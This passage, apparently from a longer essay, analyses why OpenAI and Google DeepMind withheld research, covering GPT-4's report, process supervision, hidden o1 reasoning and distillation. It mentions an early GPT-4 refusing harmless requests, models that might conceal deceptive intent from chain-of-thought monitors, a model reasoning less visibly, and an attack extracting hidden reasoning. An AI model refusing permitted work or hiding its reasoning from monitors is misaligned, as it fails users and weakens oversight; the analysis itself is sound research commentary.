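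Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was clearer in an interview that month, attributing the secrecy primarily to the fact that "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). OpenAI didn't want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason for secrecy once models were capable enough to be very harmful.

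This is only the chief scientist's account, but he was senior enough to know OpenAI's reasons, and a company that wants to look responsible has little reason to invent a commercial motive. His account differs from the technical report, in which OpenAI treated safety as a reason that already applied to models like GPT-4. The two are compatible if OpenAI wanted to make secrecy a habit before it became necessary. Even so, the main reason he gave for publishing less was commercial, and the Charter hadn't mentioned that reason.

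### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

The GPT-4 technical report is 98 pages long, including its appendices and system card. It contains several findings relevant to safety, some of which would have interested competitors.

**Predicting performance.** OpenAI's engineers forecast how good GPT-4 would be by extrapolating from much smaller models. For the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, they fitted the formula

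$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants estimated from the small models. Since $b$ is negative, the loss falls as computing power grows, but never below $c$. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The engineers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it proved very accurate.

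They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. If the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the relation was approximately

$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $\mathrm{E}_P$ is the average over a set of problems and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The engineers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions held up well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task where larger models had previously done worse, GPT-4 did better.

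OpenAI justified its work on predicting capabilities on safety grounds, saying that a developer that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare before training it. It hoped that registering such predictions in advance would become common. But the same knowledge is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a large training run. OpenAI told its rivals that reliable extrapolation was possible over a ten-thousandfold range of computing power, while withholding the engineering methods that made its models so predictable. It also left the curve's constants out of the text and drew its graphs with GPT-4's computing power set to 1, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much computing power it represented. This is close to Navaie's proposal that researchers disclose the evidence without the capability behind it.

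**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be correct. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model was highly calibrated after pretraining, but significantly less so after the later stages of training, including RLHF, that made it better behaved.

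This result was awkward for OpenAI to publish and useful to anyone relying on those probabilities. But OpenAI didn't explain which part of the later training caused the drop, and outsiders couldn't easily investigate without knowing the training method.

OpenAI also tested whether RLHF had made GPT-4 more capable, and found that the average score on multiple-choice exam questions rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved a lot in both directions. The quantitative section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while an economics exam fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The year before, Bai and colleagues had reported modest gains from RLHF in Anthropic's large models. On OpenAI's numbers, RLHF contributed little to exam performance, so publishing details about it would have advanced capabilities less than publishing details about pretraining. The comparison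 leaves out written answers, where a model that follows instructions has an advantage, and it doesn't measure how much more useful RLHF makes a product.

**Rule-based reward models.** OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to help teach GPT-4 when to refuse requests:

1. Engineers write a rubric that sorts responses into types, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with prohibited content, and a safe answer.
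2. GPT-4, acting as a classifier, receives the rubric and a response, usually with the user's request, and picks the type.
3. During RLHF, the training system turns this classification into an extra reward. On harmful requests the model earns it by refusing, and on requests known to be safe it earns it by answering.

The second kind of reward matters because RLHF had sometimes made models too cautious. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The launched version gave suggestions along with a health warning.

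With rule-based rewards and other safety measures, OpenAI made GPT-4 82% less likely than its previous model, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for prohibited content. GPT-4 also followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive topics such as medical advice. In a test designed to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI didn't report how much of the improvement came from the rule-based rewards alone.

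Like Constitutional AI, the method could help a rival build a less irritating chatbot. OpenAI explained how it works but gave few of the details needed to tune it. A lab without a model as good as GPT-4 might also have got worse classifications from the method. Still, OpenAI described an alignment method of some commercial value in the same document in which it withheld the model's size.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains the concern about acceleration most fully. The company feared that releasing powerful systems would set off a race between labs in which safety standards declined, bad norms spread and advanced AI arrived sooner. This was one of its stated reasons for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

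OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions and asked how changes to the launch would affect acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has limited effect when a product offers something new that anyone can try. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

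OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further six-month delay. The forecasters had only predicted how the delay would affect acceleration and hadn't said it was worth its drawbacks. OpenAI also wanted to learn from deployment and make the model's benefits available. But waiting would have cost OpenAI revenue, and the restraint it did choose, withholding technical details, protected revenue. Anthropic later made a similar choice when it relaxed its restraint on releases but kept its restraint on publishing.

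The system card doesn't give the forecasters' numbers. OpenAI mentions asking them about the launch's timing, publicity and method of commercialization, so the forecasts don't directly support the claim that publishing GPT-4's technical details would have sped up the race. OpenAI called its forecasting experimental and planned to develop more reliable estimates. It credits four people with "acceleration forecasting" in the list of contributors.

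### What outsiders could check

Ben Schmidt, then a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, complained on Twitter that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, says that the GPT-4 report lacks almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture, though it did confirm some educated guesses.

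This matters for the exam results because a model may do well on a test if it saw the questions during training. OpenAI checked for this by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching for them in the training data. It found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, a law school admissions test, and for 25% of HumanEval. GPT-4's LSAT score was higher on the remaining questions, and OpenAI concluded that the overlap had little effect on the overall results.

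That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI acknowledged that its search can miss questions that appear in the training data with small differences, and that it hadn't checked the much smaller RLHF dataset for exam questions. An outsider with a better method couldn't apply it without the data. OpenAI also dropped its results on BIG-bench, another large benchmark, after discovering that parts of it had accidentally ended up in the training set, which readers know only because OpenAI reported it.

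Even invited testers had limited access to GPT-4. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. One was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and didn't have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need the final version and the ability to fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the launched model.

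*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a later review, is more favorable. It credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and plain statements of GPT-4's weaknesses together. OpenAI did describe those weaknesses at length, but that doesn't answer the critics' complaint about verification, because readers still have to trust the company's measurements.

### The promise to third parties

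As a partial remedy, OpenAI said in the technical report that it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. Here OpenAI treated safety only as a reason for secrecy. ARC's experience suggests that safety is also a reason to share details, because testers who know more about a model can find more of its dangers.

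It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI kept its promise to share GPT-4's details with third parties who could advise on publication. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named any recipients or published any resulting advice, though it may have shared the details under confidentiality agreements. METR has since described having access to OpenAI's internal models and some non-public information, but that access involved newer models and was for assessing risk, not advising on publication.

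A year later, OpenAI still hadn't publicly disclosed even the size of GPT-4's dataset. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4* (May 2024), part of an index that scores AI developers on transparency, gave the model zero for this item. The researchers asked only for a figure to one significant digit, such as "4 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). They justified the score by quoting OpenAI's sentence about competition and safety.

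### After rivals caught up

By August 2025, a developer could get a model of similar ability to GPT-4 without copying it, because OpenAI had released two free *open-weight* models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The larger one scored 90.0% on MMLU at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. The test conditions differed, so the size of the gap means little, but GPT-4 clearly no longer had a lead to protect on this benchmark.

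OpenAI described these models in much more detail, in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

| Detail | GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Withheld | 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token |
| Architecture | "Transformer-style" | 36 layers, each with 128 specialized subnetworks ("experts"), four of them active at a time |
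| Hardware | Withheld | Nvidia H100 chips |
| Training compute | Withheld | 2.1 million chip-hours |
| Data | Public and licensed text | "Trillions of tokens" of text, mainly science, coding and general knowledge, with hazardous biological material filtered out |
| Later training | RLHF and rule-based rewards, in outline | Reinforcement learning similar to that of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI sold, in outline |

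The difference is smaller than it looks, because anyone who downloads a model can count its layers, parameters and experts, so OpenAI could hardly have kept them secret. A downloaded file doesn't reveal the hardware or the chip-hours, so publishing those was a real disclosure, of a kind that OpenAI had refused to make for GPT-4.

The descriptions of the data and the reinforcement learning remained vague in both cases. These are probably the parts most useful to a rival, who can't get them directly from a downloaded model. A rival could also apply them to a much larger model, so both the acceleration reason and the competition reason apply to them. OpenAI's published descriptions of its best commercial models were no more specific. For GPT-4.5, its largest model at its February 2025 release, OpenAI (2025) mentioned "new supervision techniques" combined with traditional methods such as RLHF.

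OpenAI still doesn't appear to have published GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or full training method. The risk of misuse is a weak explanation for this. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to fine-tune the larger model for biological and hacking attacks, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI also found that other open models already came close to this model on most biology tests, so releasing it would add little danger. It had similarly argued in 2019, about GPT-2, that withholding something achieves little once others have the equivalent. The same argument seems to apply to GPT-4's parameter count, since the model finished training in August 2022.

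There are other possible explanations. Rivals could combine old figures with newer ones to estimate how fast OpenAI was scaling up. Details of the dataset might expose the company to copyright claims, a reason it didn't give in the report. If OpenAI routinely published figures once they were harmless, withholding a particular model's figures might reveal that they still mattered. Or perhaps nobody at the company has had much reason to revisit the decision. OpenAI set no date for reviewing it, and the five principles Altman published in April 2026 don't mention publishing research.

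## OpenAI's research on step-by-step reasoning, published in 2023 and hidden in 2024

In May 2023, OpenAI published an alignment method that it had tested on GPT-4, along with the human labels the method used. The method also made the system better at mathematics. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had declined to say how it built GPT-4. In September 2024, it launched o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept the model's training method and nearly all of its reasoning private.

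### Rewarding each step

Language models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call this text the model's *chain of thought*. One mistake can ruin a long solution, and a model sometimes reaches the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compares two ways of training a *reward model*, which scores another model's solutions. *Outcome supervision* trains the reward model only on whether each final answer was right, while *process supervision* trains it on human judgements of the individual steps. A solution with two errors that cancel out counts as good under outcome supervision but bad under process supervision.

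The team tested both on MATH, a set of competition problems:

1. A version of GPT-4 writes many solutions to each problem, with one step per line.
2. People label each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first mistake. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, since correcting those taught it the most.
3. The process-supervised reward model learns to predict the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct. Its score for a whole solution is the product $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$. Ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.
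4. The outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, which software can check without human help.
5. For each of 500 test problems, each reward model picks its favourite from 1,860 solutions, and software checks the answer.

The process-supervised model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman and colleagues (2024) report that the outcome-supervised model did so 72.4% of the time, and that simply taking the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time. The advantage of process supervision grew as the reward models had more solutions to choose from.

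The team had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so this comparison wasn't quite like for like. They therefore ran a more controlled one on small models, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results with every amount of data. It also did better, by 72.9% to 63.8%, on science and mathematics exams that were too new to be in GPT-4's pretraining data.

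Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer too. A model rewarded only for results may learn to exploit the way they are measured, while a model rewarded for approved steps should produce reasoning that people can follow. Safer methods sometimes make models perform worse, an effect known as an *alignment tax*, and developers under pressure to ship the most capable model may refuse to use them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a *negative* alignment tax, meaning that the safer method improved performance, at least in mathematics. The company hoped this would encourage others to adopt the method, but said nobody knew whether the result would hold in other fields.

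OpenAI thus treated the commercial appeal of a safety method as a reason to publish it. Anthropic had made a similar argument about RLHF.

### What OpenAI gave away in 2023

The released dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. Human labels are expensive to collect, and the team hoped that removing this barrier would "catalyze related research on the alignment of large language models". The team didn't discuss whether the release might also speed up capabilities research or help competitors.

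A competitor could have used what OpenAI published in 2023. Besides releasing the labels, the team explained how to choose which solutions to label, which it estimated made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. The unfiltered release also contained more than 100,000 step-by-step solutions written by a GPT-4 model, the kind of text that OpenAI hid a year later. But only about 14% of them reached the right answer, so they were more useful for training a model to judge reasoning than for training one to reason.

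The team used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. It called training the solution-writing model itself with reinforcement learning "a natural next step", but intentionally left this out of the paper.

Elsewhere in the company, reinforcement learning on reasoning was starting to work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023. He spent that night at the office with a colleague, trying to absorb the prospect of machines smarter than themselves and wondering "how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI announced its first reasoning model more than a year later.

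OpenAI was publishing research on how to judge a model's reasoning at about the time it privately learned how to train a model to reason better, and the private result would have been far more useful to a competitor. The overlap in time doesn't show that Lightman and colleagues narrowed their paper to protect RLSlow. Researchers often study one component at a time, and the paper may have been nearly finished when the RLSlow results came in.

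### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The company's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explained in general terms that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, including by noticing mistakes, breaking hard steps into simpler ones and changing approach when stuck. The finished o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%.

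OpenAI also disclosed that o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each question. This was probably the most useful disclosure in the announcement for a rival, because it meant that increasing either would improve results. As with GPT-4, OpenAI published the shape of the curves but not the amount of computing power they represented.

OpenAI's o1 announcement left out the learning algorithm, the training problems and what the model was rewarded for, so readers couldn't tell whether process supervision contributed to o1. The announcement gives no reason for these omissions.

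OpenAI said it decided to hide the raw chain of thought after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". ChatGPT users would see a summary written by a model instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and said it had tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. It also published a few complete chains of thought as examples.

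ChatGPT users saw a summary of o1's reasoning, but developers who built products on the model paid for every token of reasoning without receiving even the summary, according to Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an academic study of o1's remaining weaknesses, had to rely on the number of hidden tokens because the researchers couldn't read the reasoning itself. The developer Simon Willison also objected to OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on it.

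### Leaving the reasoning untrained and hiding it

The monitoring consideration is a safety reason. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it will deceive the user, and then does so, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this. If the developer penalizes the model for writing such thoughts, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may continue without writing about it, and the monitor would find nothing. OpenAI therefore said it couldn't train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

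OpenAI's 2024 argument for monitoring o1's reasoning is nearly the opposite of the 2023 safety argument for process supervision, in which people improve a model's reasoning by rewarding the steps they approve of. Both arguments can be sound, because a labeller can check a step in algebra but not whether a statement about the model's intentions is sincere. A model trained on judgements of sincerity may learn to write whatever the labeller likes. Even so, applying the 2023 method directly to o1's reasoning would have meant losing some of the monitoring that OpenAI wanted to preserve.

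OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. On difficult prompts, including attempts to trick the model, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. Teaching a model to reason about rules sounds a lot like training policy compliance into its reasoning. OpenAI may have shown the model how to consult the rules and then rewarded only its answers, but it didn't say so in the announcement.

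A company can show users a model's reasoning without training on it, so the case for leaving reasoning untrained supports hiding it only if showing it creates pressure to train it. Untrained reasoning may contain offensive remarks or dangerous instructions. Users would post the worst examples, customers would complain, and the company would be tempted to clean up the text through training. Pachocki gives this as the main reason for the design, saying that OpenAI hid the reasoning to protect it from "supervision pressure in the long term".

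The premise is plausible, since companies do train their models to avoid embarrassing output, but it supports only part of what OpenAI did. A vetted researcher who reads raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement puts little pressure on OpenAI to clean it up. The same might be true of a developer debugging a product, who could also agree not to publish the text. OpenAI could also have filtered the raw text before displaying it, without training the original model. This would have removed dangerous passages while showing much more than a summary does. The concern about competition applies in all of these cases, because anyone who receives nearly complete reasoning could train another model on it.

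In 2024 OpenAI didn't rank its three considerations. Pachocki now calls preventing *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs, a secondary reason, and says monitoring was explicitly the bigger priority throughout. He was in a position to know, but he published this ranking two years later, when OpenAI was under criticism over how well outsiders could monitor its newest model. Sutskever's 2023 admission about GPT-4 is stronger evidence of motive because it was unflattering.

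### DeepSeek-R1 and the fuller summaries

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. MindStudio, a software vendor, describes it as comparable to o1 on several benchmarks at a fraction of the reported training cost. DeepSeek let anyone download the model, showed users its full reasoning and published a paper on the method.

DeepSeek's researchers rewarded a pretrained model mainly for correct final answers that software could check. Longer reasoning and self-correction emerged during training. They had also tried rewarding individual steps, but reported that steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and that the model could easily exploit the reward. The published method therefore drew little on the process supervision OpenAI had described in 2023, and much more closely resembled the outcome-based training Pachocki describes in his essay.

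DeepSeek's paper came about a year and a half after the first RLSlow results, but only four months after o1-preview. OpenAI kept its lead while rivals didn't know how well reinforcement learning on reasoning would scale, and lost much of it soon after making this public. The timing doesn't show how much the announcement helped DeepSeek, which may already have been working on the problem.

R1 may also not have been a fully independent rediscovery. According to MindStudio, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to train R1. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning, but accepts that its pretraining data, which came from the web, may have included text written by OpenAI's models. If OpenAI was right, its models' answers may have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but DeepSeek couldn't have learned from them how to set up the reinforcement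 learning, which OpenAI had kept secret.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that the company would soon show much more of its models' reasoning. He knew that experienced users wanted to see all of it, but he was undecided because that would help competitors distil the models. On 6 February, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries for o3-mini, its newest small reasoning model. A model still rewrote the raw reasoning to remove unsafe content, simplify complicated ideas and translate it for people who didn't use English.

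The timing suggests that DeepSeek's release prompted the change, though Weil presented it as a response to what users wanted. When asked about showing all of the reasoning, he named competition as the obstacle and didn't mention monitoring. If monitoring had been the main reason for hiding the reasoning, we might expect him to have brought it up, though he was answering briefly and ran products rather than safety research.

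OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released for download in August 2025, provided a better test because anyone running them can read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI said it hadn't directly trained this reasoning to look acceptable, advised developers not to show it unfiltered to their users, and hoped researchers would use it to study monitoring. The release shows that a company can make reasoning public without training it this way.

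The gpt-oss release isn't fully comparable to ChatGPT, where hundreds of millions of people would have seen the raw reasoning under OpenAI's own name. The gpt-oss models were also less capable than OpenAI's best commercial models, so their reasoning was less useful to competitors and probably less dangerous. But given the release, the monitoring consideration does little to explain why OpenAI hid another model's reasoning from researchers and developers. Concerns about competition and misuse better explain why it treated the two models differently.

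OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated. Other companies' models overtook both long ago, and no one is going to train them further, so OpenAI no longer has any monitoring of them to protect. It doesn't appear to have published their full training method or much of their raw reasoning. It may still use parts of the method.

### From competitive advantage to safety

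By 2026, OpenAI was presenting distillation, the training of a smaller model on text copied from a larger one, as a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had set out the argument that February in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It warned that people who copy a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards, and that chains of thought are a prime target because they reflect how the model reaches its answers. This risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold a model's reasoning than to withhold GPT-4's parameter count, because distillation takes far less computing power than building a frontier model.

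In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract what the company now calls "protected reasoning". Starting in early July, the operators manipulated their conversations with the models to expose the hidden text, without breaking into any database. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Whoever was responsible, the campaign suggests that other developers still value OpenAI's raw reasoning highly.

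In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* offered experimental support for the company's position. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained smaller "student" models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, its September model, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

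The student experiment is good evidence that a model's exact reasoning is valuable and that showing only a summary protects some of that value. It doesn't show whether OpenAI hides the reasoning to prevent misuse or to protect itself from competitors, because coding is both a skill that hackers need and one of the main things AI companies sell. In 2024 OpenAI described the same concern as a matter of competitive advantage. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the safety argument is strong now, though it may not have been at o1's launch. But if hacking were the whole concern, OpenAI would have less reason to hide its models' reasoning about poetry or tax returns. Still, dangerous reasoning may be hard to separate reliably from harmless reasoning, and general problem-solving skill may transfer between the two.

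Hiding the text also creates a safety risk. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A customer who sees only a summary may notice too late to prevent damage. OpenAI can read the reasoning and intervene, but it doesn't know every customer's intentions, and customers can't check how well OpenAI monitors the reasoning.

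### Who can read the reasoning now

OpenAI has continued to publish research on monitoring even when the results were unwelcome. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that this will become harder as models improve. The later study is a safety finding that is also relevant to capabilities, since it connects monitoring to choices about pretraining, model design and reinforcement learning. OpenAI published it ten days before explaining why it was tightening protection of the reasoning text. The company evidently considers general findings about reasoning safer to share than the text they came from.

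This makes outside access more important, because readers can't check the research on OpenAI's best models. The issue became public in September 2026, when safety researchers said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had asked developers to measure and report this in a 2025 paper he co-authored. Under an EU code of practice, developers report it to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator should receive their assessment even though the public can't read the reasoning.

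Some outside evaluators see more of the models' reasoning than ordinary users do. METR used reasoning traces in its review of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of Astra's monitorability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which probably needed access to some of the raw text to do this well. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a general rule on which outsiders qualify for access, how much reasoning they may read or what they may quote from it. Ordinary users and developers still get summaries from its commercial models, and researchers without a special arrangement can study raw reasoning only in the models that OpenAI lets them download.

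## Google DeepMind's publication review and six-month embargo

OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Google kept publishing freely for several years. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, ran his department like a university, and his staff published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

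DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, worked separately from Dean's group until 2023. In early 2022 it published its Chinchilla study, which showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, later told TIME that the lab's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the study would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to release stronger models without safeguards. He said the lab published it partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

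Lab leaders rarely say in public how they weighed the risk of accelerating capabilities when deciding whether to publish a particular paper. Chinchilla was capabilities research, and almost any safety paper would have been less useful to a rival. Hassabis's argument for publishing it resembles OpenAI's for releasing the full GPT-2. The argument is weaker when only a few labs know a finding, because publishing it still informs the rest.

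In the same interview, which TIME published in January 2023, Hassabis said that labs would soon have to think about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research but contribute none. TIME took him to be suggesting that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end. Hassabis didn't say whether he worried more about companies taking ideas, which is mainly a commercial problem, or hostile governments doing so, which is a security problem. A month later, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. Google merged their two groups into Google DeepMind that year.

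### The rules that staff described in 2025

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists. They described a tougher internal review in which researchers had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing. In *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI could face a six-month embargo.

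In *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former scientists said the company was most reluctant to release research that could benefit competitors and research that made Gemini look weak beside models such as GPT-4. A current researcher doubted that the company would publish something like the Transformer paper today. Some staff said they had left because they couldn't publish, which can ruin a research career.

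The reports of the investigation differ slightly on how the embargo worked. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes delays of up to six months for some papers and a ban on publishing others. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published the policy or a definition of "strategic", so outsiders can't tell how many papers the policy covers.

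Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field. Berkowitz also writes, without naming a spokesperson, that the company said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process helps researchers learn early which work they will be able to publish. In these accounts, the company neither denied the embargo nor defended it on safety grounds.

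Staff complained about particular kinds of paper, and a total of "hundreds" doesn't show whether those kinds are still being published. A lab could stop publishing its most useful language-model research and still publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and weather. The company's other point is more revealing, because if researchers learn at the start of a project that they can't publish the results, many will choose a different project. That leaves no blocked or delayed paper for outsiders to discover. Staff also said that the company was directing more computing power to Gemini and other commercial products, which could prevent some safety experiments.

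A six-month embargo is mild compared with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, which has lasted more than three years, and it has an end date, as Navaie recommends. For safety research, the harm from the delay depends on the subject. A general method for monitoring models may be just as useful six months later, but a study of one model's faults loses value faster. Google launched Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 that November. If researchers had finished a study of Gemini 2.5 at its launch and waited six months to publish it, outsiders would have had about two months to use the results before Gemini 3 arrived.

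### The blocked paper on ChatGPT

The Financial Times report includes one example that clearly concerns safety. According to the staff account, Google DeepMind blocked a paper that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because the company didn't want to appear hostile to OpenAI. Google DeepMind had also blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4.

Google DeepMind answered that it follows a responsible disclosure policy. Under such a policy, researchers who find a flaw in another company's product report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish.

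The company had followed this procedure with ChatGPT before. In 2023, a team led by its researchers found that they could extract several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published their paper on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI had issued a patch by then, and the team judged that it was safe to share the finding, according to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*

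A disclosure policy would explain a delay in publishing the paper, but not a decision never to publish it. Both accounts could be true if the authors thought their paper had been rejected when it was only waiting for OpenAI to fix the flaw, or if managers used the policy as a polite excuse. To tell whether either happened, we would need to know what the flaw was, whether anyone reported it to OpenAI and whether the paper came out later. Neither side has made this public.

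The motive that staff described is also unusual. A company worried about competition would normally be happy to publicize a rival's faults. Acceleration is also an unlikely concern, because knowing about a flaw in ChatGPT would do little to help other developers build a stronger model. Preventing misuse would be a good reason to keep the flaw secret until OpenAI had fixed it, but staff didn't give that reason. Google DeepMind may have feared that if its researchers published embarrassing papers about ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers would retaliate with papers about Gemini. Both companies would benefit from not publicizing each other's flaws, but their users would learn less about them. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports that Google held back work on OpenAI's weaknesses as well as its own.

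### A security researcher's account

The best named source on the review process is Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can defeat machine learning systems. He left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, four weeks before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, and that he could only publish as he did by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

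He blames the lab's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers, for not sharing two of his beliefs: that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or hedge like legal documents. The second suggests that reviewers considered the wording of papers as well as their timing. Readers can't tell from a published paper whether its wording was softened.

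Carlini kept the details of his internal complaints private because he saw no compelling public interest in sharing them, so he doesn't say whether reviewers blocked any particular paper, or whether they cited competition, reputation or misuse. He also had unusual freedom to ignore the rules and then to leave, so less established researchers may have had a harder time.

He expected Anthropic to be more open. He described a policy much like Anthropic's 2023 rule and said the company published safety research because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He admitted that Anthropic had given him special assurances and that he didn't know whether others could get them. He was also explaining his choice of a new employer, which gave him some reason to emphasize the contrast.

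His account is strong evidence that security papers went through the review and that the review made them harder to publish. It is weaker evidence about the six-month embargo, which he doesn't mention.

### Hassabis on openness after 2023

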